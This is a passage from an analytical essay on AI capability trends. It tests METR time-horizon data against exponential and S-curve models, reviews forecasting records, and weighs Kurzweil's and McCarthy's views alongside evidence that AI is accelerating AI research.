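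On a logarithmic scale, this product bends downwards from the first inflection onwards, and its doubling time keeps getting longer. METR's doubling time got shorter, from 196 days when measured since 2019 to 89 days when measured since 2024. So the proof shows how a set of S-curves can look like an exponential, but the pattern it produces doesn't quite match the data.

Ge and colleagues fitted a more flexible version to METR's data. It multiplies the underlying model's ability by 1 plus a reasoning term, so reasoning can start at zero and then speed up overall growth. They put the inflection point for underlying models at 21 November 2024 and for reasoning at 6 June 2026. The resulting curve stays close to METR's exponential until July 2026 and then flattens. Ge and colleagues conclude that continued exponential growth would need new breakthroughs on the scale of reasoning, and leave it to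 others to judge how likely those are.

### The ceiling and what came after

At t₀ the logistic formula gives L/2, so a quantity can at most double after its inflection point. Ge and colleagues don't state their ceiling, but METR's figures allow an estimate. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a time horizon of 94 minutes. Grok 4 had 109 minutes in July and GPT-5 had 138 in August. Straight lines from o3 to each of the later models give 103 and 114 minutes at the inflection point on 6 June, so the ceiling is about three and a half hours.

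Claude Opus 4.5 had already passed it. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 289 minutes, or 4.8 hours, on the same older tasks, and published that figure seven weeks before the date on the paper by Ge and colleagues, who didn't include the model. The interval, from 1.8 to 21 hours, was too wide for this result alone to refute the curve.

Later models were tested on a new set of tasks, on which GPT-5's time horizon was 55% longer than on the old set. Raising the ceiling by the same 55% puts it at about five and a half hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 was 12 hours, with an interval that only just included the adjusted ceiling. For Claude Mythos Preview in April, the whole interval, 8.5 to 55 hours, was above the ceiling. Faisal reports a time horizon of about a working week for the best models of November 2026, which is seven times the adjusted ceiling but was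 measured on a different set of tasks again.

METR's results for April also allow a small test of the other curves. In January 2026, METR published three doubling times for different starting dates. The table projects each rate forward about four and a half months from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes on the new tasks.

| Curve | Time horizon in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Logistic, adjusted for the new tasks | at most about 5.5 hours |
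| Doubling every two years | 6 hours |
| Doubling every 196 days | 9 hours |
| Doubling every 131 days | 11 hours |
| Doubling every 89 days | 16 hours |
| METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours (8.5 to 55) |

The logistic curve and the two-year claim fall below the interval, while the other three rates fall inside it. The starting value is also uncertain, with an interval of 2.8 to 12.2 hours, so one step of this kind can favour the faster curves but can't rule out the others.

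None of this rules out an S-curve with a higher ceiling. METR rejects logistic fits because its data show no slowdown, and because the early part of a logistic curve is so close to an exponential that tiny changes in the data produce very different ceilings. The relative growth rate of a logistic curve is k × (1 − h/L), where h is the current level, L is the ceiling and k is the growth rate far below the ceiling. If the ceiling were a working year of 2,000 hours, then at 40 hours the growth rate would have fallen by only 2%, and a doubling time of 3.6 months would have become two days longer. Nobody could detect that in METR's data. The data can therefore refute a ceiling close to today's level, but they provide almost no evidence for or against a distant one.

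### How the record itself can bend

METR's trend covers only record-setting models, which is reasonable for tracking what the best AI can do. But records can't fall, and measurement error has often inflated the record holder's score. If ten models were equally good and each measurement had an independent error with METR's typical interval of a factor of two either way, the highest score would be about 70% above the true value on average. The real effect is probably smaller, because METR's models take the same tasks and so partly share their errors. This bias hardly matters for growth of several hundredfold, but it could hide a slowdown lasting a few months.

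METR warns that its chart isn't a complete record of the most capable models. In the summer of 2026, for example, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 had no published time horizons.

Changing the tasks can change the curve. For its January 2026 update, METR retested only 14 of 33 models. Some of the others were no longer available, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed large changes to the software that lets a model use tools. The combined record uses old results for old models and new results for new ones, and it fits a straight line slightly less closely than the earlier record did. METR had also changed the software that runs the tests, and it checked the effect by giving five models the old tasks on both systems. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon rose from 122 minutes to 164, while o3's fell from 94 to 78. Most of the differences between the two systems could be chance, but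 they are large compared with the differences in error used to judge which curve fits best.

The choice of starting date has an even larger effect. METR's slope is 1.9 doublings a year from 2019, 2.8 from 2023 and 4.1 from 2024. Someone who picks the date after seeing the graph can mistake noise for a speed-up. *METR time horizons now 10x year* notes that METR had just six data points for the faster trend when it first suggested that progress had sped up in 2024. Keeping the date fixed and waiting for new models settles such a case, and the faster trend has survived that test. Cotra calculated that the 2019–2025 trend implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, about half of what METR found in November.

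The slope may have changed again since. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises METR's study of Anthropic in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that improves AI). METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. If that is right, no constant slope fits the whole period. Outsiders can't fully check the estimate, because Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

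### What forecasters expected

A curve can easily fit past data, because its author can choose it after seeing the data. Forecasts are harder to get right by accident. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. He joined a forecasting panel in August 2025 and was more optimistic than most of its members.

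| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (programming) | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

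Superforecasters, who have an outstanding record of predicting world events, underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI researchers badly underestimated its progress in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026.

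Todd attributes his forecasting errors to the shape of the curve. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the two trends. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a test as equivalent to a later rise from 10% to 12%, when on an exponential it is equivalent to a rise from 10% to 20%. By the end of 2025 he had corrected both mistakes, and his forecasts became more accurate.

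Not all forecasts were too low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined another survey, in which the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40% and the result was 40.7%. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. Only the forecast for Cybench, a hacking test, was as much as 20 points too low. Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion for the leading AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

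These results are strong evidence against slow growth and an early plateau. They are weaker evidence for a steady exponential, because progress with a shrinking doubling time would also beat forecasts based on the past. Most of the forecasts also gave only one number for one date, which can test the level of performance on that date but not the shape of the curve.

### What a fair test would need

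A better test would set the rules before the results come in. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a procedure for deciding whether AI has begun to speed up its own development. The steps are to choose a measure of progress, establish a baseline trend, and check whether a new model departs from it. The same steps would work for the two-year claim, with a baseline of 0.5 doublings a year. Existing measures meet only some of the requirements.

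| Requirement | Measures that meet it | Measures that fall short |
|---|---|---|
| A ratio scale | Price of a fixed test score; time horizon in minutes; odds of winning at chess | Epoch Capabilities Index |
| Fixed tasks that the best systems still often fail | The labour-market tasks of Mertens and colleagues, as of 2025 | METR's 228 tasks, nearly saturated by early 2026 |
| Old systems rerun on the same tasks | Labour-market tasks, for 41 models | METR's January 2026 update, for 14 of 33 models |
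| Cost reported | Price of a fixed test score; Artificial Analysis's index | METR's chart; Epoch Capabilities Index |
| Several kinds of work | Labour-market tasks; Epoch Capabilities Index | Chess ratings; METR's software tasks |
| A rate stated in advance | None as a routine; METR's January trends can serve | Every doubling time that someone fitted afterwards |
| Comparison with rival curves | METR's time horizon | Doubling times from two scores, as for the Remote Labor Index |

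METR's original paper compared its exponential with a straight line and with a hyperbola, a curve that speeds up until it becomes infinite at a fixed date. The exponential fitted much better than either. Ge and colleagues added the logistic curve, and researchers should also test an exponential whose growth rate changes. They should judge each curve by its errors in predicting the logarithm of new AI models' performance, as Nagy and colleagues did for other technologies.

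A test of the two-year claim should account for cost, because a company can get a higher score by spending more to run its model for longer. If each score were published with its cost, readers could test the claim both for the best system and for a fixed budget.

Rerunning old systems mostly takes planning, because outsiders can't test a model once its company withdraws it. But anyone can keep a copy of a model with public weights. Running a dozen such models from different years on every new set of tasks would show how much of a change in the curve came from the tasks.

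The price of reaching a fixed test score meets more of these requirements than any other measure, but it only shows how cheaply AI can repeat an old result. For measuring the best systems, the long tasks that Kinniment and colleagues introduced in November 2026 are a promising start, but METR would have to keep them unchanged, run older models on them and publish the slope it expects before it tests the next models.

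## Is there any reason to expect a steady law of AI progress?

A trend that has lasted ten years is more likely to continue if we know what causes it. Kurzweil thought exponential growth happens because better computers help people build even better ones. McCarthy thought human-level AI depends on new ideas, which nobody can schedule. The feedback Kurzweil described is real, but it produces a constant doubling time only under special conditions. AI progress has also sped up since 2024, which counts against any fixed doubling time.

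### Kurzweil's growth model

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil included a small mathematical model of computing. V is the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumed that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows in proportion to computing power because engineers design computers with computers:

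V = c₁ × W

dW/dt = c₂ × V

Replacing V with c₁W gives dW/dt = c₁c₂ × W. A quantity that grows in proportion to its own size grows exponentially, so

W = W₀ × e^(c₁c₂t)

where W₀ is the knowledge at the start. V grows at the same rate, and both double every ln 2 / (c₁c₂) years. If c₁c₂ is 0.347 a year, the doubling time is two years and stays at two years.

However, Kurzweil's data showed a doubling time that had shrunk from three years to one. To explain this, he added spending on computing, N, which grows exponentially at a rate n. New knowledge then depends on all the computing that people buy, N × V, and the growth rate of V becomes

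c₁c₂N₀ × e^(nt)

The growth rate itself now grows exponentially, which Kurzweil called double exponential growth. (The solution he printed has a slip. It reduces to a constant raised to the power t², which makes the growth rate rise in a straight line. His equations do give a double exponential.)

Kurzweil's model shows how growth can lead to faster growth, but it doesn't match the history very well. In the formula he fitted to 20th-century machines, the growth rate rises 3.4-fold per century, or 1.2% a year. The model makes the growth rate proportional to spending, so spending on computing should also have grown by only 1.2% a year. Spending must have grown much faster than that, since computing in 1900 meant little more than mechanical calculators and punched-card machines. Extra spending therefore seems to have raised the growth rate far less than the model predicts.

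### Why constant returns matter

Even with constant spending, the model gives a steady doubling only if returns to knowledge are constant, so that twice the knowledge always produces new knowledge twice as fast. We can relax this assumption by writing

dV/dt = c × V^φ

where φ (phi) measures the returns. Kurzweil's model has φ = 1. The table shows what happens at other values if V starts out growing at the rate of one doubling every two years.

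| φ | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.4 years | 3.4 years | 4.8 years |
| 0.8 | 2.1 years | 2.5 years | 2.8 years |
| 1 | 2.0 years | 2.0 years | 2.0 years |
| 2 | 1.4 years | 0.7 years | 0.4 years |

In the last row, V becomes infinite after 2.9 years, so the equation must stop describing reality before then.

Kurzweil called his assumption that V is proportional to W conservative, because separate inventions multiply each other's effects. If a better circuit and a better processor design each double a computer's speed, the two together quadruple it. If we include this multiplying effect by making V = e^(kW), then dV/dt = kV × dW/dt = kc₂V², which is the φ = 2 case. Kurzweil's model therefore gives a steady law only because it leaves out the multiplying effect, which he believed was real.

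A steady doubling is also possible when returns diminish, provided that research effort keeps growing. If N is now research effort, the growth rate is c × N × V^(φ − 1). When φ is below 1, the last factor shrinks as V grows, so N has to rise just fast enough to keep the growth rate steady. The doubling time then depends on how quickly the industry expands its research, and it lengthens when that expansion slows.

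### One S-curve after another

Kurzweil expected the doubling to continue across a series of technologies, not within any single one. He argued that each method follows an S-curve and that a new method takes over as the old one flattens. He counted five methods in the 20th century: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. In his reply to Jaron Lanier on Edge, he gave the example that engineers eventually couldn't shrink vacuum tubes any further without losing the vacuum, and transistors replaced them. He added that the pressure to find a new method increases as the limits of the old one become apparent.

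That pressure gives engineers a reason to look for a successor, but it doesn't guarantee that they will find one in time or that it will improve at the same pace. Transport is an awkward case for Kurzweil because he accepted that it was at the top of an S-curve. He said communication had met much of the need for travel, so there was little pressure for a new method. This may be partly true, but if it's enough to excuse a stalled technology, it's very hard for any stall to count against the law.

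Critics of long exponential trends often compare them to the growth of a rabbit population in a new habitat, which stops when the food runs out. Kurzweil replied that technology's main resources are nearly unlimited, because each generation of tools helps to make the next and new possibilities keep arising in the world. But his explanation for the shrinking doubling time also requires spending to grow exponentially, and spending can't outgrow the economy for long.

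### Why McCarthy expected no schedule

McCarthy devoted most of his lecture to what he thought AI was missing. He thought a human-level system must learn a fact by being told it, without a person redesigning the program. It must also infer the reality behind appearances and reason about things with no exact boundary, such as the rocks that make up Mount Everest. And it must consider events that didn't happen, such as what would have followed if another car had come over the hill. He thought these requirements applied to neural nets as much as to programs based on logic.

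One of McCarthy's examples was finding a building's height with a barometer. The expected answer uses the difference in air pressure between the top and the bottom. But one could also drop the barometer from the roof and time its fall, compare its shadow with the building's, or offer it to the janitor in exchange for the answer. Nobody can list in advance all the common-sense facts that might help. McCarthy also wrote that what a system can learn is limited by what it can represent. A program that can't represent a janitor's wish for a barometer won't find the janitor solution, even if it runs a thousand times faster.

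This helps explain why he doubted that faster computers, more axioms or bigger neural nets would be enough. Kurzweil agreed about the axioms. In the same Edge essay, he rejected programming human intelligence link by link, as in "some huge CYC-like expert system."

McCarthy's range of 5 to 500 years is about what one would expect if a single breakthrough were missing and could come at any time. Suppose the breakthrough has the same chance of arriving each year, and the average wait is 147 years. Then the chance that it arrives within five years is about 3%, and so is the chance that it takes more than 500. McCarthy didn't make this calculation, and the average wait was chosen to fit his range.

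McCarthy's "No" to a Moore's law for AI could mean that AI performance doesn't grow regularly, that nobody can measure it well enough to tell, or that no trend of this kind leads to human-level AI. The evidence is strongest against the first reading. Chess programs' odds of winning doubled about every two years for two decades, though unevenly, and METR's time horizon grew roughly exponentially from 2019 to 2025. The difficulty of measurement is a good objection, since general ability still has no agreed unit, but McCarthy didn't raise it on his slides.

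The lines after McCarthy's "No" fit best with the claim that such trends don't lead to human-level AI. That claim is compatible with any doubling time. Chess programs could have doubled their odds of winning every month without any of them understanding why a janitor might want a barometer.

### Scale and new ideas since 2012

McCarthy thought Go programs were much weaker than chess programs because a Go program has to divide the board into regions, analyse each separately and then work out how they affect one another. He said research on this had hardly started. In 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. It combined a search through possible moves with neural nets trained on human games and on games against itself, so its developers didn't have to write down the theory of regions that McCarthy was looking for.

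McCarthy had allowed for this. He wrote in his slides that neural nets "should work eventually", though with a more general approach, and that a learning system might reach human level without people understanding how to do it. Language models can now accept new facts in plain English and answer questions about what might have happened, and they learned to do so mostly from text rather than from axioms. McCarthy's research programme was a poor guide to how this would happen, but his forecast was less specific and has held up better.

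It is hard to say how much of the progress came from scale. AlexNet, the network that began the current boom in 2012, used decades-old methods with much faster chips and a much larger set of labelled images. This looks like the "more of the same" that McCarthy dismissed. Training compute for the leading language models grew 10,000-fold between 2020 and 2026, far more than the factor of 1,000 on his slide.

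But new methods made it possible to use that computing well. In 2017, researchers at Google introduced the transformer, a neural network design that lets each word in a text draw directly on the others and processes many words at once during training. Patel and Han found that older designs tended to break down in very large runs, which suggests that more computing would have done much less without such changes. In 2024, OpenAI's first reasoning model showed how much reinforcement learning could improve performance.

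In a 2024 study of language models, Ho and colleagues tried to separate the effects of better methods and more computing. They found that methods improved rapidly between 2012 and 2023, but that extra computing contributed even more to performance. They estimated that the transformer cut the computing needed for a given result about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress in methods. That is only about a sixth of the total progress in methods over the 11 years, so most of that progress came from other improvements.

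Ideas that arrive irregularly can still produce a fairly smooth curve if they are small and frequent. Suppose that each new idea doubles performance and that ideas arrive at random, once every two years on average. Ten years will bring five ideas on average, give or take about two, so growth could easily range from 7-fold to 150-fold. Now suppose that ideas arrive five times a year on average and each improves performance by 7%, a tenth of a doubling. The average growth over ten years is still five doublings, but the typical range narrows to between 20-fold and 52-fold.

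Steady growth in computing would smooth the curve further, but a large idea can still change the slope, as reasoning models seem to have done in 2024. Forecasters who extended the earlier trend could not have known when this would happen, which is close to McCarthy's point about scheduling.

McCarthy's claim is hard to refute because he didn't define a "fundamental new idea". Someone who agrees with him can count the transformer as fundamental. Someone who disagrees can say that it is a neural net, that reinforcement learning is decades old, and that the main change was scale. Kurzweil's theory has the same problem, because he can call either technique a new method that took over from an old one.

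### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made a more specific case against Kurzweil in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), an article in MIT Technology Review. According to AI Impacts' summary, *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that people could get the software by understanding the brain in detail, copying a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch. They thought none of these would succeed by 2045.

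Allen and Greaves's main reason was the "complexity brake", by which they meant that the more scientists learn about intelligence, the more complicated the next level turns out to be. They also argued that brain science advances irregularly, through discoveries such as the brain's ability to rewire itself, and isn't speeding up exponentially. Copying a brain wouldn't avoid the problem, because researchers would still need to know how its parts behave. In terms of the growth model, they were arguing that φ is well below 1.

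Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, compared his law to thermodynamics, in which the behaviour of a gas is highly predictable even though nobody can predict the path of one molecule. The comparison works when progress consists of many small, independent steps, but much less well when further progress depends on one discovery.

Kurzweil's other answer was that the brain's design is simpler than the brain. He had made this argument to Lanier ten years earlier, when he estimated that describing the brain's connections takes a million times as much information as the genome contains. The genome therefore can't list the connections and must instead specify a simpler process that starts with a lot of randomness and organises itself through experience. This is a good reply to the claim that scientists would have to understand every circuit separately, but a short set of instructions can still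 be very hard to work out.

AI Impacts concluded that the article didn't give enough evidence that progress would be too slow, and that judging this would require comparable measures of how far brain science and AI had come and how fast they were moving. Since then, AI has advanced mainly by building systems from scratch. In 2001, Kurzweil had mentioned training large neural nets to understand language as one possibility, but he thought reverse engineering the brain was more promising. The complexity brake may therefore apply to neuroscience without having slowed AI very much.

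The best-known evidence that progress gets harder over time comes from the chip industry. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found that keeping Moore's law going took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had roughly 43 years earlier, in the early 1970s. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times in that period, so each doubling took on average about 14% more researchers than the one before.

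In the growth model, this corresponds to a φ of about 0.8. If the industry had kept its research staff constant, the doubling time would have lengthened as in the second row of the table. Moore's law remained fairly steady because companies kept hiring. In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil mentioned that Randy Isaac of IBM saw Moore's law as a set of industry expectations and goals. This view fits the hiring well, because companies that expect their rivals to double the number of transistors in two years have a strong reason to pay for as much research as it takes to do the same.

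In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, Naam considered what diminishing returns would mean for AI that designs better AI. He supposed that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design one 40% more intelligent than itself. The next improvement would be 19%, and the gains would keep shrinking until intelligence had doubled in total.

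The ceiling comes from giving each AI only one attempt of fixed length. If the AI could keep working, and each unit of intelligence did the same amount of work per day, its intelligence would grow linearly without limit. This growth isn't exponential, so Naam's doubt about a sudden take-off still holds. But the assumption that the work needed grows with the square of intelligence is based on an analogy with some computations, and nobody has measured how it grows for intelligence.

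### AI that speeds up AI research

AI companies now use AI to develop AI, which is the kind of feedback Kurzweil described. METR examined the effect of this feedback at Anthropic in an assessment published in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent 11 weeks at the company. They interviewed about 15 employees and looked at internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment for the work.

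METR based its estimate of a roughly twofold speed-up on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The index's arbitrary zero doesn't affect this result, because METR compared gains rather than scores.

Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models might be too low, or that Anthropic might tune its models to tests less than other companies do. The 1.4 figure is probably more relevant to a claim about AI in general.

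The speed-up could also have been a single jump. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could see one large step at Claude Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after. That interpretation is much harder to defend once Anthropic's unreleased models are included. The difference matters because a lasting increase in the rate would shorten later doubling times, while a single jump would not.

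*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. METR tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. If Anthropic is improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before, AI assistance adds about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and the pace without it would be about 1.2 times the old one.

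Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. The forum post *over eight months of progress in two* notes that Anthropic credited the jump at Mythos to human efforts but didn't share the details. The first part of the speed-up may therefore have come from the kind of discovery McCarthy thought nobody could schedule, and a later part from the feedback Kurzweil expected.

METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but it wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic removed from the published version had several plausible interpretations.

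Even fairly weak feedback could have a large effect. Suppose AI makes research effort grow in proportion to V^s. Combining this with the effect of existing knowledge gives dV/dt = c × V^(φ + s). With the chip industry's φ of 0.8, the doubling time lengthens if s is below 0.2 and shrinks if it is above. There is no particular reason for s to be exactly 0.2, so a constant doubling time would be a coincidence. The value of φ may be quite different for AI research, but a constant doubling time would still require φ + s to equal exactly 1.

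### Designing experiments and choosing problems

Researchers can study the feedback more directly by giving AI systems research to do. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models design AI experiments and interpret the results. It used eight research tasks, such as choosing text for training a language model. The model being tested described each experiment, and a separate coding agent, the same one for every model, ran it. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100 chip.

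Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to do the same tasks with the same coding agent, and used the best human attempt at each task as the baseline. If the expert needed 20 hours of computing to reach a score and the model needed 10, the model was twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37, and cost about a thirtieth as much.

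Between 2023 and December 2025, the efficiency of the best models doubled every 14 months. Since then it has doubled every 3.0 months (interval 1.7 to 5.0). But the models' final scores relative to the experts' doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period and didn't speed up.

Both results come from the same experiments. They can differ because extra computing often improves a score only slightly once a solution is already good. Suppose the score is proportional to computing raised to the power a. If efficiency doubles every 3.0 months and the score every 14.6, a is 3.0 / 14.6, or 0.21, and twice the computing raises the score by only 15%. A small improvement in the final result therefore corresponds to a large saving in computing. A company with limited chips benefits from that saving, but it doesn't mean that the discoveries themselves are improving as fast as the efficiency.

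When Jaffe and Sherburn put the faster trend into the AI Futures Model, which forecasts AI progress, the median date for artificial superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They called this substitution naive. The tasks were easy to check and gave quick feedback, and the efficiency trend could change with other tasks, other experts or a larger computing budget.

TasteVal also gave the models their research problems, whereas the fundamental ideas McCarthy had in mind often begin with someone choosing a different problem. AI seems to be weaker at choosing problems. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had strong preferences. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers. Guessing would give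 50%, and 92 pairs are too few to distinguish the model's result clearly from that.

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of research but did much worse at matching specific approaches. This method would penalise a model for a brilliant idea that no human had yet published, so it can't test whether AI is capable of the surprises McCarthy had in mind.

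*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found a similar divide in political economy. The newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. If the same is true of AI research, AI could make each experiment much cheaper while large changes of direction still depend on people and come as irregularly as before.
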